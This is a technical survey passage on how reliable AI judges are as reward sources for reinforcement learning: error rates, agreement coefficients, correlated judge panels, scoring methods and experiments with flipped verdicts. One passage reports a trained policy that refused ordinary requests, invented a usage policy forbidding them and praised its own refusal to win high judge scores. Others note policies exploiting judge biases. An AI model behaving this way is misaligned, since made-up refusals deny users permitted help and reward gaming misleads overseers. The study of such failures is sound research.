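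As in the earlier estimate, false acceptance matters more when good responses are rare. If only 5% of the policy's responses are good, 81% of the responses this judge passes are bad. Uncertainty in the false acceptance rate alone puts that figure between 72% and 86%.

Critiques need two other measures: the share of the judge's points that are valid, and the share of the responses' flaws that the judge finds. Suppose reviewers identify 50 flaws in a set of responses. The judge makes 60 points, and 45 of them are valid and identify 30 of the flaws. Then 75% of the points are valid, and the judge finds 60% of the flaws. Both measures are needed because a judge that mentions only the most obvious flaw will score well on the first, while one that criticizes everything will score well on the second. A later section covers how to check the individual points.

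### Why reliability coefficients depend on the sample

A reliability coefficient may reflect how much the responses vary in quality more than how accurate the judge is. Zhu shows this with KR-20, a standard coefficient for checklists that measures how consistently the criteria separate stronger responses from weaker ones. KR-20 was 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free labels, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's overall error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the responses varied in quality.

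The intraclass correlation has the same weakness. Yagubyan deliberately chose good answers, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The noise variance of 0.36 made up 45% of the total variance because the answers differed so little. If their quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise had stayed the same, noise would have made up 8%. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns for this reason that deliberately widening the range of scores raised its figures for agreement between people and judges.

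For GRPO, a sample with a narrow range of quality may be more realistic, because the responses in a group are often similarly good. An audit that mixes excellent and terrible responses can therefore produce a high ICC for a judge that cannot rank the responses in a typical group. The trainer should sample several responses per question and calculate the ICC within questions as well as across them.

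For verdicts, a common coefficient is Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the worked audit, the judge agrees with the labels on 84% of responses and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.68. If only 5% of the responses were good, the same two error rates would give 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.25. Kappa would fall because good responses were rarer, even though the judge was no worse at recognizing good or bad ones.

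Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main figure to report because raw agreement makes the judge look better than it is. In their data, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement with three equally common outcomes corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. The rest is probably because the 85% excludes pairs that people called ties. Zhu recommends reporting false acceptance and false rejection rates. These are more useful than kappa for training because the trainer can combine them with the policy's current success rate.

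### Changes of wording and changes of judge

Repeated judgments under one instruction cannot show how much the judgments depend on that instruction. Item response models can separate the two. They come from educational testing, where they distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat the responses as the students and different wordings of the instruction as the questions. Under wording *p*, response *j* receives a rating of at least *k* with probability

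$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the response's quality, which stays the same under every wording. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a rating of *k* or more has a 50% chance, so a wording that makes the judge stricter has higher thresholds. The factor $\alpha_p$ sets how sharply the ratings rise with quality. The model estimates $\theta_j$ from the judge's own ratings, so $\theta_j$ is quality as the judge perceives it, including any systematic errors.

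Choi and colleagues tested seven judges by adding typos and extra line breaks to the instruction and replacing words with synonyms. On the fluency of summaries, their index of inconsistency across wordings was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini; they consider values below 0.10 acceptable. They also interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this reliability, too, depends on how much the responses vary, and the results support the objection. All seven judges had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when they answered yes or no to whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, which suggests that the criterion or the replies caused the low values, rather than a lack of capability in all seven judges.

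Scores can vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared both effects on scores from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was about 0.05 across repeated scores from one judge and 0.10 to 0.22 across three different judges, depending on the criterion. The judges differed partly because they applied different standards. When checking whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference.

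A newer judge may be no more accurate than the one it replaces. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to the larger Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a difficult set of comparisons. Across four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, no step changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points on any set of comparisons, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Norman and colleagues point out that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. If that happens during training, the reward may rise because the judge has become more lenient. A trainer can detect this by keeping a fixed set of labeled responses and rerunning the judge on it.

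### Panels of correlated judges

A majority vote among several judges can cancel their errors, but only if they err on different responses. If the errors of *n* judges have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged how one sentence relates logically to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

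When the nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time overall, almost the same as the best single judge, at 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes when it compared responses to prompts.

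More capable judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each were equivalent to about 3.5, but they were right only 63% of the time, so independence is not enough by itself. A mixed panel of six frontier judges and five open ones was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

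Sampling the same judge several times is the least helpful way to add votes. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated samples, and taking five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Adding a judge from a different model family helps more than adding another prompt. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge, unlike Kohli's panel.

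Suppose three judges each pass 20% of bad responses, as in the worked audit. If their errors were independent, a majority would pass 10% of bad responses and all three would pass 0.8%. Under the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use for correlated votes, a correlation of 0.56 raises these figures to 19% and 10%. Training on the majority vote would then reward almost as many bad responses as training on a single judge, and about half of them would have passed unanimously.

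Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to find such errors without labels. They fit a model related to the item response model, with separate terms for the pair of responses, each judge and each change in conditions, such as a stricter rubric or a swapped order. A verdict counts as risky if the judges are divided, if one judge's confidence does not fit the rest of the panel's or if the preference depends on the conditions. On a large set of chatbot comparisons, the majority disagreed with the human label 34% of the time. This fell to 19.5% among the half of the verdicts with the lowest estimated risk, and to 25.2% among the half on which the judges agreed most. The method flagged one wrong but unanimous verdict because the preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. But it infers quality from the panel's consensus, so finding an error that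 every judge makes under all the conditions still takes trusted labels.

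## Eliciting numerical ratings

A trainer can get a number from a language model in three ways. The judge can write a score, software can average the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, or a separate reward model can output a number directly. A score of 8.3 would mean something different under each method.

### Written scores and weighted means

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and read the number in its reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each score. The software picks the most probable score or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the written score leaves out the probabilities of the other scores.

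Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early study of replacing human feedback with AI feedback, used the whole distribution. Their judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and they computed

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x,y)$$

Here *P*(*i* | *x*, *y*) is the probability of the score *i*, scaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. The result, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, was the reward. With a small PaLM 2 model as judge, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the starting model 74% of the time.

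Suppose a judge gives two responses these probabilities (the figures are invented):

| Score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 0% |
| 7 | 30% | 10% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 40% |
| Most probable score | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted mean | 7.6 | 8.3 |

The judge writes an 8 for both responses, so GRPO would give them the same advantage, but their weighted means differ by 0.7 points. Drawing one score at random for each response would put B ahead 57% of the time, produce a tie 32% of the time and put A ahead 11% of the time. The average of many such draws would approach the weighted mean, which takes only one call to the judge and has no sampling noise. Computing it requires the token probabilities, which some providers of hosted models don't offer.

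Ties like this one are common. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score pairs of responses from 1 to 9. The most probable scores tied for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. In those ties, the response labeled as better had the higher weighted mean about 70% of the time. A scale from 1 to 99 reduced Llama's ties to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%, presumably because most of the probability still fell on a few numbers. Across models, prompts and test sets, the weighted mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

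*TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same case in theoretical terms, arguing that the mean preserves more of the distribution than a single score does. The mean still loses information, since a response that the judge would score 6 or 10 with equal probability has the same mean as one that would certainly get an 8. Taking the mean also treats the step from 8 to 9 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which nothing in the prompt guarantees. And because the probabilities only describe which score the model is likely to write, a judge can assign 99% probability to a 9 when that score is wrong.

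### Reward models with a scalar output

A scalar reward model starts as an ordinary language model. The trainer replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), and trains the model on pairwise preferences. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. For a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻ to the same prompt, it is

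$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)}}$$

The fraction is the predicted probability that the judge prefers *y*⁺. If the preferred response gets a reward of 2 and the rejected one gets 1, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training adjusts the rewards more strongly to correct the order.

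Only the difference between the two rewards appears in the loss, so rewards of 102 and 101 would fit the data as well as 2 and 1. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that pairwise data can therefore identify only relative rewards. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the arbitrary constant added to their rewards can differ from one prompt to the next. A reward of 2 on one question may go to a worse answer than a reward of 1 on another. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward of each response group, but it makes any fixed cutoff unreliable, such as keeping every response with a reward above 1.5.

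The size of the reward difference is also easy to misread, because it reflects how predictably the judge prefers one response, not how much better that response is. If a judge always rejects the answer with a missing comma, the reward model learns a large gap for a trivial flaw. Lee and colleagues kept some of the judge's uncertainty by training on its probabilities, such as 60% to 40%, instead of on wins and losses. A 60–40 label corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.41.

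A reward model takes little compute to run, but it learns from responses written before the policy's training begins. As the policy changes, its responses resemble those examples less. Lee and colleagues call this problem staleness, and they proposed direct scoring by the judge partly to avoid it.

### Scores that bunch near the top

Judges often use only the top of the scale they are given. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case during training. The policy writes a plan for solving a programming problem, and a second model with fixed weights turns the plan into code. Half of the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate.

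When Han and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to supply the quality score, it gave 573 of 600 plans the maximum of 1.0, and the mean score was 0.990. If those scores were spread at random, all eight plans in a group would get 1.0 about 69% of the time, and there would be no difference in score between them. Some of the plans may have deserved full marks, but probably not 95% of them, since the trained system solved only about half of the test problems.

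Han and colleagues' main method uses a trained reward model instead. They built its training data by planting errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing case, in copies of sound reasoning. The model learned to predict scores on five criteria and an overall score. An added Bradley-Terry loss trained it to score the sound version above the flawed ones. On mathematics problems held out from training, it gave the sound versions an average score of 0.933 and the flawed ones 0.273. It ranked the sound version higher in 99.15% of pairs, and in 97.79% for small arithmetic slips, which were the hardest errors to catch.

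The choice of scorer also affected the policy. Average accuracy on four programming benchmarks was 54.9% with the trained reward model, 51.5% with the prompted judge and 52.3% with no quality score. The prompted judge's saturated score added nothing useful and may have done slight harm. The comparison is limited because the prompted judge was a small model from 2024 and the held-out test used the same kinds of planted errors as the training data. Han and colleagues also don't report how widely the reward model's scores spread on the policy's own plans, which is the spread that matters in a response group.

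When a judge gives many responses the same written score, the probabilities it assigned to that score may still differ. One response may get a 10 with 99% probability and another with 60%, and a mean of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would separate them. A trainer can check for such differences by computing weighted means for a few hundred responses before deciding to train a reward model.

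### Scales that drift

A judge may give the same response an 8 under one prompt and a 7 under another. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changed three details of the prompt that should not affect the score: the order in which the rubric described the score levels, the labels for those levels, and the reference answer shown to the judge. All three changes shifted scores, and some judges were more sensitive than others. The study recommends listing the levels from highest to lowest, labeling them with letters or Roman numerals and, where possible, including a reference answer that would earn full marks.

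Judges also use the same scale differently. When Dalerci and colleagues had judges check whether answers were faithful to their sources, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823 to the same answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that such offsets between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's overall score on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, under the default settings. Differences between individual questions were larger, but averaging over the whole benchmark evens them out without removing a judge's offset.

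Under GRPO, such an offset cancels out unless different judges score the same group. Suppose Mistral-Large-3 scores four of eight equally good responses and GPT-4o Mini scores the other four. The first four would be rated 0.075 higher, and the policy would learn from a difference that exists only between the judges. Every response in a group therefore needs the same judge, judge version and prompt. The same applies to stored ratings that a trainer combines to fit a reward model.

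### What averaging repairs

Even ratings on a stable scale may be too noisy to show the differences that training depends on. Yagubyan measured noise of about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale, which means a margin of ±1.2 points around any single rating. The average ratings of the two answers to a question differed by much less, 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. At that noise level, a trainer would need about 22 ratings of each answer to establish a difference of 0.36 at the 95% confidence level, and about 77 for 0.19.

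Averaging *k* independent ratings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*k*. With noise of about 4.5 points out of 100, as in the short-story grading, the mean of six grades has a standard deviation of 4.5/√6, or about 1.8. If one story deserves three points more than another, single grades put them in the right order 68% of the time, and averages of six do so 88% of the time. Halving the standard deviation from 1.8 to 0.9 would take 24 grades per story.

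Averaging grades reduces noise but does not remove a bias that all the grades share, and it may make that bias easier to learn. Suppose the judge adds six points to every story that opens with a line of dialogue. The averaged reward still includes those six points but has less noise to obscure them, so the policy may learn to open with dialogue sooner than it would have from single grades.

Repeated grades help only if they differ, which they rarely do at a temperature of zero. A judge that scores without reasoning first doesn't need repeated calls, because the weighted mean already gives the average that repeated scores would approach.

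### Small differences under group normalization

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as *DeepSeekMath* does, can magnify small differences between ratings. Suppose one group of four responses gets ratings of 2, 5, 5 and 8, and another gets 8.0, 8.1, 8.1 and 8.2. After division, the advantages in both groups are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a gap of 0.2 points, which may be noise, changes the policy as strongly as a gap of 6.

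*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains this by treating each reward as true quality *f* plus noise with variance τ². The variance within a group is then roughly

$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

If rating noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, real differences account for 92% of the reward variance in a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points. They account for only 10% in a group where that standard deviation is 0.2 points. Dividing by each group's reward standard deviation gives both groups advantages of the same typical size, while without division the first group's would be about 3.3 times as large.

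*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) also concludes that judge noise harms GRPO only when it is large relative to the true differences within a group. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, derives a lower bound on the error in each question's update. For a given level of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the question's rewards, so questions whose responses receive the most similar rewards produce the noisiest updates.

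*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also tested the remedy by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a Bradley-Terry style reward with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the score on a creative writing test from 61.1% to 68.1%. GPT-4o judged both tests, so the gains reflect an AI judge's opinion. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards, which is consistent with the explanation because those rewards have no noise. Subtracting the mean without dividing is therefore the safer default for ratings from an AI judge.

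### Judges that reason before scoring

Many judges now write out their reasoning before they give a score. The reasoning usually settles the score, so nearly all the probability falls on one number. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking GPT-4o to explain itself first cut the average standard deviation of its score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted mean is then close to the written score, and the noise moves into the reasoning, which may come out differently next time. To reduce that noise, the trainer has to sample the reasoning several times and average the scores. In the same study, which used models from 2024 or earlier, weighted means were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

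Counting wins is another way to get a graded number from a judge that reasons. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same data to train a scalar reward model and a judge that writes its preferences. The judge was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of that advantage disappeared when the reward was its probability of preferring a response to a fixed reference. This happened because the probability expresses confidence and often collapses toward 0 or 1 after reasoning. They then rewarded each response for the number of other responses it beat, or for its rank against a few reference responses. These rewards raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.8% to 41.3%. However, comparing every pair requires many judgments, since a group of eight responses has 28 pairs.

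Reasoning may improve a judge without improving the policy trained on its ratings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using ratings from 0 to 9. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference for quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies with each judge's weighted mean rating as the reward and used gpt-oss-120b to evaluate them. Agreement in the table is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect.

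| Judge | Agreement with the reference | What happened to the policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, learned to reason by trial and reward only | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 4B, first copied the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, first copied the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

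A judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed test did not predict how well its policies scored. The 4B judge that had copied the reference's reasoning agreed with it slightly less than the 14B judges did, yet its policies scored far higher. Longer reasoning also helped, since the successful 8B judge wrote about 980 tokens per judgment and versions that wrote about 200 or 40 produced weaker policies.

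But the high scores did not reflect good responses. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the model refused an ordinary request, invented a usage policy that forbade it and then praised its own refusal. This strategy earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b and won about 90% of creative writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1.

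In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the opposite ranking with judges that chose between pairs of stories instead of rating them. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the gap between them.

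The two studies may disagree because their reference models differed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reference reasoned at length, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' reference was a 32B model that answered immediately, as did their best judges. Each study may partly have measured how closely a judge's preferences matched the reference's. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility, and when they had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, the policies trained with immediate-answer judges won only 42. Neither study had people systematically evaluate the trained policies' outputs, so it remains open whether reasoning before scoring makes a better reward. To find out for a particular task, a trainer would have to run a short training with each kind of judge and ask people to compare the results.

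## Using yes-or-no verdicts and checklists

Yes-or-no verdicts avoid two problems with numerical ratings, which can drift over time and bunch near the top of the scale. The difficulty is instead in choosing the question. A broad question such as "Is this answer good?" leaves the standard to the judge, much as a rating does, while a narrower question covers only one aspect of the answer.

In the simplest design, the reward is a single yes-or-no verdict on each response. This suits a task with one right answer, but it suits the ankle question less well, because an answer would have to meet every requirement to pass. An answer with one omission would get the same 0 as an answer with nothing right, and a policy that went from three faults to one would get no increase in reward.

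### Good and bad labels without pairs

Stored verdicts can also train a policy directly, without a reward model. Direct preference optimization needs two responses to the same prompt, but many records contain only one, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) for data of this kind. KTO compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model. Let *s* be the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to write the response than the frozen copy is, and let *z* be the average of *s* over the policy's own responses. In outline, the loss for one labeled response is

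$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} w_{\text{good}}\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(s - z))\right] & \text{if the label is good} \\ w_{\text{bad}}\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - s))\right] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to changes in the policy. The two weights let the trainer compensate for having many more labels of one kind. Training makes the good responses more likely than under the frozen copy and the bad ones less likely. Because σ flattens at both ends, a response labeled good has little effect if the policy assigns it a very low probability. This offers some protection against wrong labels but slows learning from difficult, correct examples.

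Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that such labels have another weakness because nobody recorded the reasons for them. One person may reject an answer for a factual error and another for its tone, so the policy learns from an unknown mixture of standards.

### A checklist as a weighted share

A rubric makes the standards explicit by asking for a separate verdict on each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the verdicts into a reward by computing the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

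$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the rubric for the ankle question gives a weight of 5 to a correct dose, 3 to the warning and 2 to the advice about food. The answer with the right dose and the advice but no warning earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

The weights also determine which faults an answer can make up for. With these weights, an answer that has only the correct dose scores 0.5, and so does an answer that includes the warning and the advice about food but gets the dose wrong. GRPO would treat the two as equally good, although a wrong dose could injure someone. Raising the first weight from 5 to 6 changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.45, but the dangerous answer still gets nearly half the full reward. If nothing should make up for a wrong dose, the trainer can set the reward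 to 0 whenever the correct dose is missing.

A judge's errors also change the effective weights. Suppose the judge passes 95% of answers that state the warning, but also 55% of those that don't. On average, stating the warning then raises the pass rate by only 40 percentage points, so its weight of 3 acts like a weight of 1.2. If the judge makes no mistakes about the advice on food, that criterion counts for more than the warning. A trainer who sets weights by importance alone will therefore give too little weight to criteria the judge checks badly.

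### How random errors scale learning

The same arithmetic applies to a single verdict. Let *a* be the judge's false acceptance rate and *b* its false rejection rate. A good response passes with probability 1 − *b*, and a bad one passes with probability *a*. With rewards of 1 and 0, these probabilities are also the expected rewards, so the expected gap between a good and a bad response is

$$(1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

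The gap is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68 for the judge in the worked audit, which has *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.12.

Subtracting the group's mean keeps this factor intact. If a share *p* of the responses is good, the expected mean reward is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*, and the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{good}} = (1 - a - b)(1 - p), \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = -(1 - a - b)\,p$$

The reward of *a* that every response can expect regardless of quality cancels out, and the same factor multiplies what remains. With two good responses out of eight, the judge from the audit shrinks the advantages from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.51 and −0.17 on average, so the policy moves in the right direction but about two thirds as fast.

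When the factor is zero, the verdicts carry no information about quality, and the policy drifts at random. This is the case for a coin flip, a judge that passes everything (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and a judge that passes 90% of responses whatever their quality (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1). When the factor is below zero, bad responses pass more often than good ones, and training makes the policy worse. The derivation assumes random errors, so the factor no longer predicts the effect of training once the policy learns to exploit one of the judge's errors.

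The result is exact only when the trainer subtracts the mean without also dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that this division introduces a second factor, the standard deviation of the error-free rewards divided by that of the noisy ones. Errors usually make the rewards vary more, especially when good responses are rare. With the judge from the audit, very large groups retain 61% of the error-free signal if a quarter of the responses are good, but only 35% if 5% are good. In groups of eight, the figures are about 64% and 56%. The second factor is always positive, so it can weaken the signal but not reverse it.

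### Experiments with flipped verdicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same factor and tested it by corrupting verdicts on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, and the software flipped some of them at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The results are averages over five runs:

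| False acceptance | False rejection | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of the factor predicted the direction of learning in every row. Its size predicted the outcome less well below zero, where a factor of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that response length may have contributed. The software failed any response that hit the length limit, so if the model wrote longer responses as it got worse, false rejections would have increased.

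The two rows with a factor of 0.3 show that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same total error. The model gained 3.2 points when the judge's only errors were false rejections and 1.8 when they were false acceptances. Division by the standard deviation offers a partial explanation. If the model solved every problem 12.8% of the time, groups of eight would retain about 33% of the error-free signal under the false rejections and 27% under the false acceptances. In addition, 83% of the programs passed at the start by the judge that makes false acceptances are bad, whereas the judge that makes only false rejections passes no bad programs.

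This ranking may not hold for long training runs. Rad and colleagues derive formulas in which the share of bad responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*² over *t* steps if the judge never rejects a good response, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. False rejections should therefore be the greater obstacle late in training, which is evidence against their finding, although they cite the result as support.

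The theory also predicts that random errors change how fast learning proceeds but not where it ends, as long as the factor stays above zero. At a factor of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to test whether the endpoint stays the same.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training can work even when many verdicts are wrong. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward of every answer for a random 40% of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. Reversing 40% of verdicts reduces the factor to 0.2. Training failed at 50%, where the factor is zero.

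Llama-3.1-8B did far worse. Its accuracy fell to 0 when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although the factor was 0.4 and should only have slowed learning. They attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, but the training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), may have added to the problem. In this older method, a second network predicts the reward, and the prediction serves as the baseline. Reversing the rewards for a group of eight wrong answers has no effect under GRPO, since all eight still have the same reward. Under PPO, however, all eight rewards can exceed the prediction, and the policy then learns from the wrong answers. If a model answers one question in ten correctly, a 30% reversal rate means that 79% of the answers with a reward of 1 are wrong.

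The Qwen result may also be weak evidence of how much a model can learn from noisy verdicts. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" regardless of correctness, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before declining. Much of the gain from 5% therefore seems to come from bringing out reasoning that the model had already learned. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, adds that entirely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. When shown the first 60% of each problem in the test, that model could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory.

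El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses on some models. They also flipped verdicts at random, but one response at a time, and subtracted the mean without dividing. Their tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. The column headings give the false acceptance rate first and the false rejection rate second:

| Model and test | No errors | 10% and 20% | 30% and 40% |
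|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Qwen3-4B lost 27 points at a factor of 0.3, while Lv and colleagues' model lost 4 points at 0.2. Several differences in method could explain the larger loss. El Mansouri and colleagues report final rather than peak accuracy, and they used a penalty that pulls the policy back toward its starting model. Errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy, and further training does not recover the difference. Rad and colleagues' theory gives the same result when it includes a penalty, so their claim that errors affect only the speed of learning holds only without one. Gupta and Joshi note that the runs left out clipping,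 a standard limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points in a short test.

Studies disagree on whether errors do more damage when they affect whole groups or single responses. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the verdicts on single responses only slows learning, so they reversed the verdicts on whole questions. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite from a study by Plesner and colleagues, in which flipping 10% of single verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2 points.

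### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the correct reward on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each noisy reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With the rates from the audit, a pass becomes 1.18 and a fail becomes −0.29, so a good response has an expected reward of exactly 1 and a bad one exactly 0. However, the formula does not identify which verdicts were wrong. Once the trainer subtracts the mean, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel this scaling, so for standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors in the verdicts.

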